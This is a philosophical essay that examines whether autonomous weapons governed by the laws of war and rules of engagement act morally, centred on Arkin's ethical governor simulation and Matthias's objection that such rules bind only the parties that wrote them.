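# Whom the laws of war and rules of engagement bind when they serve as moral rules for robots

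## What the laws of war, rules of engagement and their domain of validity are

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some engineers and governments propose that such a weapon acts ethically if it obeys two sets of rules that already govern human soldiers: the laws of war, which are international law, and rules of engagement, which a state or alliance gives to its own forces. Critics answer that not everyone accepts the laws of war and that each side writes its own rules of engagement, so a robot that obeys both follows one party's morality.

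Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) demonstrate the proposal with a simulation in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. A simulated unmanned aircraft flew a set path with authority to attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks inside marked kill zones. A separate component, the ethical governor, checked each attack command against stored rules before it reached the weapons. In one run, the aircraft came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The software identified the soldiers, and the control program issued the command to attack. The governor blocked the attack because one rule forbade strikes on targets close to a cultural landmark, and the prototype counted the cemetery as a landmark.

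People had already made a very similar decision. In July 2006 American forces in southern Afghanistan saw more than a hundred Taliban fighters at what was probably a funeral and held their fire. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, NBC reported that army officers had wanted to use missiles from a Predator drone, but that their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. In its own statement, the military gave no reason and said only that coalition forces "hold themselves to a higher moral and ethical standard than their enemies".

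The same restraint has been described in three ways. The simulated rule was labelled "Laws of war", NBC referred to rules of engagement, and the military spoke of morality. A mourner in the cemetery survives the afternoon under any of them, but how far he can rely on that protection the next day depends on which one applies. The law obliges his enemy to spare him, whereas the enemy's headquarters can withdraw an order to do so. CBS News also noted that American defence officials had repeatedly declined to promise that they would always avoid such sites.

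### The laws of war

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict. *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes their main purposes as protecting people who are not fighting or have stopped fighting, and limiting the weapons and tactics of those who are fighting.

Part of this law comes from treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. States later added protocols to them and wrote separate treaties on particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. The other main part is customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as legally required. Custom matters because, as the ICRC points out, it binds even states that have not joined important treaties. It matters even more in civil wars, where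 relatively few treaty rules apply. There it also binds armed groups fighting against a government, although such groups cannot sign the Geneva Conventions.

Three rules on conducting attacks come up often in arguments about robots. One of them, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which strike military and civilian targets without distinction.

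Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state that it forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". They classify the rule as customary law in both international and civil wars. It compares the harm and advantage expected at the time of the attack, so the outcome does not determine whether the attack was lawful. The rule does not specify how many civilian deaths destroying a convoy or a bridge would justify, so anyone who wants a machine to apply it has to supply a figure or scale from elsewhere.

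Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to avoid civilian harm or at least keep it low. The attacker must verify that the target is military, give civilians an effective warning, and consider a different time, weapon or tactic. The duty extends to what is feasible, meaning what is possible in practice given all the circumstances, including military ones. Defenders must also avoid, as far as they can, placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas.

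A separate body of law, called *jus ad bellum*, determines whether a state may go to war. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another state only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The laws of war, or *jus in bello*, apply as soon as fighting breaks out and, according to the ICRC, whether or not either side's cause is just. In its casebook, the ICRC defends this partly on the ground that the people caught up in a war are not responsible for their state's decision to start it. Denying them protection because their government broke the Charter would be arbitrary.

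Lawyers call this the equal application of the laws of war. Opponents would give more rights to the side with the better cause. *The equal application of the laws of war*, an article in the ICRC's journal, rejects their proposal as unsound in conception and impossible to put into effect. Under the existing rule, a soldier in an invading army and a soldier defending his town against it have the same legal permissions when they fight each other. A robot could therefore obey the laws of war perfectly throughout a war of aggression, which is awkward for the idea of an ethical robot.

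### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are directives from a state or alliance on when, where and how its own forces may use force. In the primer *Rules of Engagement*, Phillips (1993), a Canadian naval officer, gives as a classic example William Prescott's order at Bunker Hill in 1775 not to fire until his men could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. The formal definition that Phillips takes from the American Joint Chiefs of Staff refers to a government's directives to "its own" naval, ground and air forces. Governments and senior commanders issue the rules to units in the field. Much of the content is secret because an opponent who knew exactly what would draw fire could exploit that knowledge.

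Rules of engagement are based partly on law. In wartime, they are a way to make sure that troops follow the Hague and Geneva Conventions, and Phillips counts protecting neutrals among their main purposes. He also describes a diagram by Ashley Roach, an American naval captain, that shows rules of engagement as a smaller circle entirely within the circle of what the law allows. On this view, they can be stricter than the law but cannot authorize anything illegal.

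Politics is often the reason rules of engagement permit less force than the laws of war. During the Falklands War of 1982, the British admiral Sandy Woodward expected London to tell him that the enemy must fire the first shot. Phillips thinks the law allowed Woodward to fire first, but the government wanted the world to see Britain as the wronged party. When American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986, Washington allowed their crews only one pass over each target because it did not want any of them shot down and taken prisoner. Both rules restrained force, but neither was meant to protect the people on the other side.

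Rules of engagement serve the purposes of whoever issues them, so two forces in the same war can have different rules. *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, a Geographical Imaginations blog essay on an American air attack in Afghanistan, cites a Human Rights Watch report on one such difference. American forces under Operation Enduring Freedom had a much lower threshold for using lethal force than the international coalition fighting beside them. The American rules also allowed "anticipatory self-defense", and Afghan villagers had no way to know which force's rules applied to an aircraft overhead.

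A rule about attack can be a prohibition, a permission or an obligation. The rules about attack in the laws of war are largely prohibitions, and none requires anyone to shoot. In the simulation by Arkin and colleagues, obligations to fire came from the rules of engagement, such as the rule that the aircraft must engage enemy convoys. The governor allowed an attack only if no prohibition forbade it and at least one obligation required it.

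### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Predator over the Afghan funeral was not an autonomous weapon, since people controlled it remotely and decided whether to fire. Arkin's simulated aircraft would have been one. Writers disagree about where to draw the line between these cases. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* quotes two analysts, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who said that no internationally agreed definition existed when they wrote. Cook adds that many disputes over whether these weapons are legal stem from an unstated disagreement about what "autonomous" means.

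Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy's research office, call a machine autonomous if, once activated, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some areas of operation. The word does not imply free will here, and they deliberately set aside questions of personhood and moral responsibility. People still make choices in such a system, but they make them earlier. In the simulation, they marked the kill zones and set the required certainty about a target before the aircraft took off.

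### Domain of validity

The domain of validity of a rule is the set of people, places and situations for which it gives a genuine reason or justification for acting. For example, the rules of chess give a player a reason not to move a rook diagonally, but they give a passer-by no reason to do anything.

Two entries in the 2009 prototype show how rules with very different domains can look alike in software. A rule from the laws of war forbade attacks on civilian hospitals, and one from the rules of engagement forbade attacks on enemy units outside the mission boundaries. Both had the type "prohibition", and either was enough to block a strike. Arkin and colleagues stored the two sets of rules separately, and their design required special two-key permission for any change to the laws of war. But the field that recorded a rule's origin was for human readers, and the governor did not use it directly.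 Outside the software, a doctor in the hospital has a complaint if the aircraft breaks the hospital rule, whichever side she is on, but an enemy soldier just beyond the boundary has none if the aircraft's commander decides to move the line.

It helps to ask separately whom a rule binds legally, whom it binds morally, and to whom someone could justify it.

A rule legally binds a person when a legal system makes it binding on them. The rule about hospitals legally binds both sides of a war, while the rule about mission boundaries is an order to one force. Strictly speaking, neither rule binds the robot. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are duties of the parties to a conflict, and a party uses the software to try to carry them out.

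A rule binds a person morally when that person has sufficient moral reason to comply with it. Some laws do not meet this condition. American statutes once required citizens to help return escaped slaves to their owners, and there was no sufficient moral reason to obey them. A moral rule can also bind people before it becomes law. It was wrong to kill a helpless wounded soldier long before the first Geneva Convention protected such soldiers in 1864. So a robot's compliance with the law does not by itself establish that it acts ethically. Anyone who claims that it does must also give a moral reason to comply with the law. Possible reasons include the consent of states and the lives that the law saves.

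Justification concerns the people affected by the result. In another run of Arkin's simulation, the aircraft found an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor selected a bomb and a release point that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, because the priority assigned to the convoy allowed limited collateral damage. The figures were hypothetical, and proportionality may well permit such a strike. Still, anyone justifying it to the taxi's passengers would have to defend the priority and the allowance, both set by the attacker's side. The mourners in the cemetery are easier to satisfy, since they are unlikely to object to a restraint on their enemy just because the enemy alone wrote it.

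The soldier in the convoy is a harder case. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that using autonomous weapons disrespects their human targets by violating a "martial contract" between human combatants. If they are right, a strike could satisfy every rule in the governor's memory and still wrong the soldier it kills.

### How the dispute began

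In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a project to the US Army Research Office that aimed to hold robots to the laws of war and rules of engagement that human soldiers already have. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that he received $300,000 over three years, which paid for a survey of opinion, a design and a working prototype. Arkin called the project "a hard sell", and the grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department. Lin and colleagues offered a modest defence of the idea in 2008. They argued that engineers need only build a robot that behaves better than human soldiers, not a truly ethical one, and that for this it seems enough to program compliance with the two sets of rules, though that might be less simple than it sounds.

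The philosopher Andreas Matthias attacked the idea in two papers published in 2011. In one, he questioned whether the concept of an ethical governor is philosophically sound. In the other, *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (Matthias, 2011), he accused Arkin of a "fundamental confusion" between laws, rules of just war, terms of engagement and moral rules. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that the military writes rules of engagement for a particular conflict, whereas morality is meant to let people decide impartially, and an impartial rule would sometimes favour the enemy.

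Matthias also complained that rules of engagement are not under democratic control, while Phillips describes them as how a democratic government controls its forces. Even if Phillips is right, that government answers to its own voters, who don't include the people in the cemetery and the taxi.

Defenders of Arkin's approach can reply that the laws of war are the closest thing enemies have to a shared standard. The strength of this reply depends on where those laws get their moral force. On the agreement view, they bind morally because, and as far as, the parties have accepted them, so it matters a great deal who has accepted which laws. On the individual-rights view, the morality of killing in war depends on each person's rights and liability, so even unanimous acceptance would not make the laws morally binding. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that independent third parties, rather than the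 military, would have to design a robot's moral rules, and that the public would have to be able to inspect them.

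## The case for programming robots with the laws of war and rules of engagement

Matthias wanted independent third parties to write a robot's moral rules. People who defend Arkin's approach think states have already written most of them. Since 1864, governments have negotiated the laws of war, put them in writing and taught them to their soldiers. Rules of engagement adapt those laws to particular missions. An engineer who programs a robot with both sets of rules holds it to the same standard as the soldier it replaces, without having to decide what makes an action right.

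### Borrowed rules instead of a moral theory

The main moral theories can disagree about cases that come up in war, so it would be hard to decide what makes an action right. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, so a robot built on their theory might bomb a funeral if the expected military gain outweighed the expected suffering. Deontologists think some acts are wrong however much good they do, so a robot built on their theory would need a list of those acts. Virtue ethicists start from good character, so the engineer would have to work out what a brave or merciful machine does. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robot software of 2008 could not fully accommodate any of these theories. They suggest that, in the meantime, military robots can obey the laws of war and rules of engagement as "a proxy for a full-fledged morality".

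Lin and colleagues see two advantages in programming robots with the laws of war and rules of engagement. Engineers can ignore philosophical disputes about general moral principles, and they can largely ignore the relationship between morality and law, which Lin and colleagues call a minefield. They think that what is legal in military situations is a reasonable approximation to what is moral.

An engineer can plausibly ignore disputes about general principles, as most soldiers do, but the relationship between morality and law is harder to avoid. Judging how well the law approximates morality takes some idea of what morality requires, so someone has to make that comparison even if the engineer does not. Lin and colleagues offer the proxy only as an interim solution with shortcomings. They warn that a robot that only obeys fixed rules could do "horrible things" in a situation its programmers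 had not foreseen. They would rather combine rules with machine learning and send a robot only into situations it can handle.

Lin and colleagues see no special ethical concern in rules of engagement that stay within the law. A commander might program a robot with an unlawful rule, but he could give the same order to soldiers. Lin and colleagues expect robots to be an improvement, because a properly programmed robot would refuse the order, whereas armies train soldiers to obey. Their example is a loosened rule that permits attacks across the border of a country with which the force is not formally at war. To recognize that such a rule is unlawful, a robot would need not only the rules on conducting attacks but also the law on when a state may use force, which Lin and colleagues count among the laws of war.

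The philosopher MacIntosh (2016) gives another reason why an engineer can do without a complete moral theory in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*. People divide moral work. Legislators make laws, judges interpret them, and police officers arrest people who seem to have broken them. Likewise, a private has different responsibilities from a corporal. No one has to master all of morality to do one of these jobs well, so a robot only needs to be competent at its own. MacIntosh counts the laws of war and rules of engagement among the rules of thumb that can make it competent. They do not cover all our moral duties, but someone who follows them will usually act defensibly.

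MacIntosh also thinks that the rule of law is a reason to prefer machines. Its purpose is to have people live under impartially applied principles, but human enforcers get tired, take sides and lose their tempers. Programmers can take their time, while colleagues check their code and interest groups look for bias. Suppose a government wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its allies will use the weapons to take revenge. MacIntosh suggests that it could instead use autonomous weapons with its own programming, and so interrupt the cycle of revenge. The losing side would then face rules written by a foreign government, but it might well prefer them to its neighbours' revenge.

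### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin says he is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do, and he expects this to reduce civilian deaths and damage to civilian property. He does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, and his main argument does not depend on the law being a perfect guide to morality.

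This gives his defenders a good answer to the complaint that such a robot carries one side's morality. An Iraqi family driving up to an American checkpoint in 2006 was already subject to American rules of engagement. A robot that broke the laws of war less often than the soldiers did would make the family safer, though they would have no more say in the rules than before. But this answer works only if soldiers break the laws of war fairly often and robots would break them less.

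Arkin relies on a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office for evidence about soldiers. The office surveyed soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Just under 10 per cent reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission.

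The survey collected questionnaire answers from one side in one war. The answers do not show how often troops broke the laws of war, and troops with ugly opinions may not act on them. The survey also found that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels, and that violations were more common among troops who had lost a member of their team. These findings about causes support Arkin's case better, because a robot would not feel anger or want to avenge a teammate.

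Arkin gives six reasons to expect robots to do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, and it has no emotions to cloud its judgment. It could have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and combine information from more sources before firing. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin says this probably contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, a robot working alongside soldiers could report their violations, which human comrades often would not do. In the survey, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a colleague who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant.

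Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A machine lacks fear and anger, and a commander can sacrifice it without hesitation. But Arkin makes clear that superior sensing was a forecast, and the absence of fear and anger is of little use if the machine cannot tell a farmer from a fighter. Software can also mistake an airliner for a warplane, even though it does not experience stress.

Arkin also borrows a list from the writer Hugo Slim of reasons why people kill civilians in war, including revenge, profit and genocidal thinking. He considers all of them alien to artificial intelligence. But some of the reasons, such as punishing a population or helping to win the war, are policies that a robot could carry out without hating anyone. Preventing this would require a rule that the robot's commander could not easily remove, which Arkin's design tries to provide.

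### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and colleagues named their component the governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe limits. It either lets a proposed attack through to the weapons or replaces it with a nonlethal response. Arkin and colleagues describe this as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before any shot. Since the governor works on the output of the control program, engineers could add it to many different robots.

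Each rule in the governor is a small data record. Its fields give the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its origin (the laws of war or the rules of engagement), and a short and a full description for human readers. Other fields hold a classification that helps the software order the rules and show whether the rule is active. The last field holds the rule's logical form, which the software evaluates. For example, the prohibition about cultural landmarks applies only if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and the target is close to such a landmark.

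The design stores the laws of war in long-term memory because they seldom change. Changing them requires two-key permission, presumably so that no single person can rewrite them. Long-term memory also holds standing rules of engagement, which persist from one mission to the next. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, both prohibitions and obligations. An operator can override a rule by marking it inactive in its active field, and the governor then ignores it.

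When the control program proposes an attack, the governor goes through four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, outside intelligence and mission data into statements such as "target within kill zone". The sensors also supply a degree of certainty about what the target is. If this falls below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not attack, although it could manoeuvre for a better look.
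2. It tests the active prohibitions. If any of them applies, the attack is off.
3. It tests the active obligations. If none of them applies, the attack is also off.
4. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected damage within the limit for that target.

The first three steps amount to a short formula. Let D stand for "the target is identified with enough certainty", F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations. The governor moves on to the fourth step only if

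D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ)

is true, that is, if the identification is good enough, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

No obligation, however urgent, can outweigh a prohibition in this scheme. The governor also withholds fire unless a rule requires the robot to shoot, so the robot would never shoot if both memories were empty. This makes the governor more restrictive in one respect than the laws of war, which leave a soldier free to attack a lawful target without orders. The governor has no category for an attack that is permitted but not required. Under the algorithm, if a target that the robot identified earlier has surrendered or is wounded, the robot treats it as a non-combatant and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner.

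The governor handles proportionality in the fourth step. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release point from which that weapon would do so. It discards any point that would break a prohibition, such as one that puts a hospital inside the blast. For each remaining point, it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to buildings and casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly troops, and keeps the point with the least. If even that is too much given the importance of the target, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, there is no attack.

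A table sets the most collateral damage that the governor may accept at each of five levels of "military necessity", which here means the priority of the target. The table grades damage as none, low, medium or high.

| Military necessity of the target | Worst collateral damage the governor may accept |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

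Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical, so someone would have to supply real ones for a real system. In the table, levels three and four allow the same damage, and level five allows even high collateral damage. Whoever set the real values would have to make decisions like these, and would also have to decide how many deaths count as "low", because the damage is graded in words.

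The argument that codified law spares engineers a choice of moral theory is weaker here, because the law forbids excessive civilian harm without defining how much is excessive. Arkin and colleagues therefore had to turn to moral philosophy. They describe the estimate of carnage as utilitarian, and they guide the search by the philosopher Michael Walzer's Principle of Double Intention. As Lin and colleagues explain it, soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also try to reduce the risk to them, even at greater risk to themselves. The principle does not settle how much risk a soldier must accept. That question is easier for a robot, since its own survival may count for nothing, but how many civilian deaths a target justifies remains unsettled.

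### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and colleagues developed a series of test scenarios and describe two in detail. The simulated aircraft carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs. For the demonstration, its control program tried to attack every enemy target it identified, so only the governor could restrain it. The targets expected in the area were small enemy units, which the programmers assigned a military necessity of two.

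In the cemetery scenario, the governor generated several statements about the target, including that it was a group of soldiers, that the aircraft had identified it, that it was within the kill zone and that it was close to a cultural landmark. These statements triggered the rule about landmarks, so the governor did not go on to check the obligations or search for a weapon. The software reported to the planning system which rule had stopped the attack. The aircraft would then have continued its mission.

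In the convoy scenario, the governor went through all four steps. A hospital stood just west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition ruled out the attack itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applied, so the governor searched for a point at which to release the GBU-12. It rejected one point because the blast would have damaged the hospital, violating the prohibition on harming hospitals. It also rejected points that would have damaged the apartment building, because a target of this priority justified only limited collateral damage. It chose a point that spared both buildings and allowed the attack, even though the people in the taxi might die.

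The hospital survived because a rule protected it whatever the value of the target. Only the table protected the apartment building, which would have lost that protection if the target had been at level five.

The choice of bomb is also open to question. In Arkin and colleagues' hypothetical figures for attacks on a small convoy, the GBU-12 has a 90 per cent chance of success and endangers non-combatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance and endangers them within 20 feet. The published algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one whose damage is tolerable, so if it found an acceptable place to drop the bomb, it would not compare the bomb with the missile. If each of the four Hellfires had an independent 20 per cent chance, together they would have had about a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, probably without damaging the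 taxi. A commander might reasonably reject those odds, but the duty to take precautions requires him at least to consider using the missiles.

The simulations show that programmers can write some of these rules as logic, and that software can apply them consistently and stop an attack that another program has ordered. This is a real result, because it was not obvious that one component could combine absolute prohibitions with a graded limit on civilian harm. The simulations do not show how well the governor would work in a war, because Arkin and colleagues do not compare it with human soldiers, and two scenarios that the designers built themselves are not enough to estimate an error rate.

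Arkin and colleagues also assumed the hardest part, which is identifying people and places correctly. A robot can obey the rule about hospitals only if it recognises a hospital, and everything in the governor depends on telling combatants from non-combatants. They call accurate discrimination "a major assumption" of the research, though they believed it would eventually be possible. In the cemetery, the software received the correct label for the group at the graveside, but at a real funeral it might have to pick out the soldiers among their parents and children.

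### Later work on the same approach

Arkin had been cautious from the start. Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* reproduces the conclusions of his 2007 technical report, in which he called his first steps "very preliminary" and listed four daunting problems, including turning treaties into something a machine could use and making clear who was responsible for a lethal robot. In a later article, written after he had built the prototype governor, Arkin still called the work very preliminary. He repeated all four problems and added a fifth, developing perception good enough to tell combatants from non-combatants.

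By then he had added other components to the design. With Ulam he worked on an "ethical adaptor", which would change a robot's behaviour by a process modelled on moral emotions, and with other colleagues he worked on software to advise people about their responsibility before a mission. Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when the Defense Department intended to use his system, "if ever".

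Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal (2019) also separate permanent rules from mission rules in *Towards Responsible Autonomy*, a policy study that the Dutch defence ministry paid for but did not endorse. They recommend that designers program robots with core rules of engagement that have the principles of the laws of war built in. An open architecture would then let commanders add rules for each mission. This resembles the governor's two memories, though it is a recommendation and not a working system. They also advise the army to plan for adversaries whose robots operate on lower ethical standards, so they evidently do not expect every army to program the same rules.

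Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, want to check the whole mission before the robot leaves, whereas Arkin's governor checks each attack as it comes up. They work at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, and some had been testing control software on underwater robots since the 1990s.

The system represents a mission as a network of goals, each with up to three outcomes. The robot may succeed, fail for good, or recognise that the goal has become incompatible with an ethical constraint. In the last case it can move to a different goal, which might be to consult a human commander before using lethal force. Software translates this network into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, in which a program can prove statements about the mission, including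 that the robot will not break a constraint however the mission unfolds. The system is meant to give commanders a readable mission plan and a guarantee they can trust.

The guarantee is conditional, however. The ontology includes a property stating that a given vehicle can recognise an imminent violation of a given constraint, and the proof assumes that property is true. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to notice when it is about to break a rule. They also assume that the mission plan has already settled any conflict between ethical priorities. The logic around the rules was more rigorous than in Arkin's ethical governor thirteen years earlier, but this work still assumed the same perception.

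Brutzman and colleagues also make a broader claim about the rules themselves, writing that frameworks rooted in the laws of war have worked in collaborative military operations "even across varying human cultures". If so, the rules would be more than the morality of one country. The claim is surely partly right, since forces from many countries do manage to fight together under common directives. But they offer no evidence of their own for it, and collaborative operations take place among partners, who can come from many cultures without including the enemy.

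MacIntosh considers the objection that a robot programmed with existing law would only implement a local conception of morality, such as that of the United States rather than Iraq. He replies that programmers can also give a robot rules for finding the right rules, just as a constitution contains rules for deciding whether a law is valid. Only a few moral principles compete, such as respecting natural rights or maximising happiness, and he thinks they mostly require the same actions. He also believes that moral disagreement is shrinking because people are discovering moral truths.

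This reply goes further than the proposal it defends, because MacIntosh's robot would have to investigate which moral principles are correct, and Lin and colleagues recommended existing rules so that nobody would have to settle that question. His examples also give limited support. A constitution can be used to test the laws of only one country, and his evidence for growing agreement is that modern states increasingly balance free markets with welfare. Elsewhere in the article he offers the law of North American countries as a good first approximation to morality, which an Iraqi critic might take as confirming the objection.

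MacIntosh also concedes that fully understanding law means knowing that people should sometimes break it, and that no further law can always tell them when. A robot that obeyed blindly would therefore fail to understand the law it was applying. He thinks imperfect rules may still be good enough for a robot in a limited role. But the ethical governor can refuse an attack only on grounds that someone built into it: a prohibition, the lack of an obligation, doubt about the target or too much expected damage. A soldier can refuse a lawful order to bomb the convoy because he sees children in the taxi, even if the table allows the attack.

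## The objection that these rules bind only those who made or accepted them

In Arkin's convoy scenario, the side that sent the aircraft also wrote the rule to engage enemy convoys and decided how much harm to bystanders it would accept in attacking one. The people in the trucks and the taxi had no part in either decision. Matthias thinks that, for this reason, such rules can't serve as a robot's morality, even if the robot always obeys them.

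### The argument in steps

In the abstract of his 2011 article, Matthias charges Arkin with confusing laws and rules of engagement with moral rules, but gives no reasons. He gave them a year later to Reisener and Lehr, mostly by attacking rules of engagement. They asked him whether moral war robots would be possible if independent people designed them, the public could read the code and there were a moral consensus on conduct in war. He conceded that such a machine might conceivably act better than a human, but said that the real world does not meet these conditions.

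The steps below reconstruct his argument from the abstract and the interview.

1. Moral rules claim to hold impartially, for friend and enemy alike.
2. One force writes rules of engagement for its own troops in a particular conflict.
3. The laws of war hold because people accept them, and not everyone does.
4. So neither set of rules is valid for everyone whom the robot might kill or spare.
5. A robot that obeys both sets therefore follows the rules of a party, or of a group of parties, and not morality.

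The claim about the laws of war in step 3 goes further than anything Matthias says in the interview, but without it the objection would apply only to the rules of engagement. Hardly anyone disputes step 2, since it closely matches the American definition that Phillips quotes.

Step 1 needs a qualification, because people can act partially under an impartial rule. A mother who pulls her own child out of a river before a stranger's child favours her own, but few people would call her immoral, because any other parent may do the same. An army could defend its partiality in a similar way, since the laws of war let each side attack the other's soldiers and protect its own. But rules of engagement don't have this symmetry. One army may accept high civilian casualties for an important target while its enemy accepts none, and neither has to ask the other.

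Matthias does not claim to have a better set of rules for the robot. He told Reisener and Lehr that philosophers have no idea how morality works, and that people reason like Kant in one situation and like Aristotle in another. Lin and colleagues faced a similar difficulty and concluded that engineers should borrow existing rules for the time being. Matthias concludes instead that programming a moral agent is especially hard when nobody can say exactly what morality is. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a borrowed rule can be the best one available and still fall short of morality. Matthias's objection depends only on the claim that morality is impartial.

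### The Kosovo example

Matthias supports his criticism with an example from the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which he says Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target if it is flying within the enemy's territory. Matthias takes the second rule to cover every aircraft that flies in enemy airspace under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, including airliners, which the first rule protects. He concludes that the rules contradict each other and that this alone makes them unfit to guide a robot.

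Whether they contradict each other depends on the meaning of "enemy aircraft". If it means an aircraft of the enemy's armed forces, they do not conflict, since a fighter jet is not a civilian object. If it means any aircraft registered in the enemy's country, or any aircraft that its controllers direct, an ordinary airliner is both protected and a target. The sentence that Matthias quotes does not settle which meaning applies, and it does not mention a civil aviation authority, which appears only in his explanation of the sentence.

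The military reading is more plausible because an airliner in normal service is a civilian object under the rule of distinction, and rules of engagement are supposed to stay within the law. A lawyer who found both sentences in the same document would take the sentence about civilians to limit the one about aircraft. Matthias's example therefore probably does not show that anyone had authorised pilots to shoot down airliners.

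It does show how much a programmer would have to add. Calling something a legitimate target permits an attack on it, but Arkin's governor has no category for permissions. The programmer would have to leave the rule out or turn it into an obligation to engage enemy aircraft. If the rule became an obligation, the apparent contradiction would do no harm in the software, because the governor tests prohibitions first. An airliner that the sensors had labelled as civilian would be safe whatever the obligations required. But if the software labelled the airliner only as "enemy aircraft", no prohibition would stop the attack. A human lawyer would know from general knowledge that the airliner might also be civilian, but a programmer would have to write that connection into the software.

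Matthias's example concerns how well the rules are drafted, which does not show whether they are partial. Two enemies could negotiate a muddled rule together, and one army could write a consistent set of rules for its own benefit. He therefore needs a separate argument to show that rules of engagement are not impartial.

### Why an army might not want an impartial robot

That argument is about motives. Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that an impartial rule would occasionally favour the enemy, which must not happen from a military point of view. The military therefore makes sure that the machine's interpretation of morality favours its own side.

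In his 2011 abstract, Matthias makes a related point about the name "governor". The owner of a steam engine does not want it to run too fast, so he has no reason to tamper with the device that limits its speed. An ethical governor, by contrast, prevents an army from making an attack that it may badly want to make. Matthias argues that this clash of interests, which did not arise with the original governor, makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed.

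This objection has some merit, because in Arkin's design the attacker's side sets the limits and its operator can switch a rule off. If a prohibition blocks an important strike, the people who most want to remove the prohibition may well be able to do so.

But an army can tolerate a rule that helps its enemy, as American forces in Afghanistan did when they held their fire at the funeral. An army may accept such a rule because it hopes for similar treatment, because its allies insist on it, or because its officers think that some attacks are wrong. Matthias's suspicion is more convincing where a rule leaves room for judgment. An army that would never delete the rule about hospitals might still count twelve deaths as "low" collateral damage when its enemy would have set the limit at three.

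A self-interested motive also doesn't make a rule invalid. Matthias points out that the US Army paid for Arkin's research, and says it is no wonder Arkin reports successes. The funding is a good reason for others to check his results. But suppose a general forbids attacks on hospitals only because he fears bad publicity. The patients could reasonably worry about what he will do once reporters leave, but his motive wouldn't give them grounds to object to the rule.

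### Prohibitions and obligations to fire

Matthias treats rules of engagement as a single body of rules, but his objection is much stronger against the obligations in it than against the prohibitions. A surgeon in an enemy hospital neither helped to write the rule against bombing it nor consented to that rule. Her consent was not needed, because the rule restrains other people's violence and takes nothing from her. But the obligation to engage enemy convoys may get a truck driver in the convoy killed, so he can demand a justification for it. An order from the attacker's headquarters would explain why the strike happened, but would give him no reason to think it justified.

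The rules in Arkin's governor divide in much the same way. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, while the rules of engagement supply some prohibitions and all the obligations to fire. So the rules with the broadest international support can only restrain the robot, and every rule that can require it to attack comes from one party to the war.

An attack passes the governor's formula if the identification is good enough, no rule prohibits the attack and at least one rule obliges it. No matter who writes the rule, a new prohibition can therefore only remove attacks from the set that passes, and a new obligation can only add them. Any attack that passes with the extra prohibition would also have passed without it, while an extra obligation leaves every attack that already passed in the set and may let in others.

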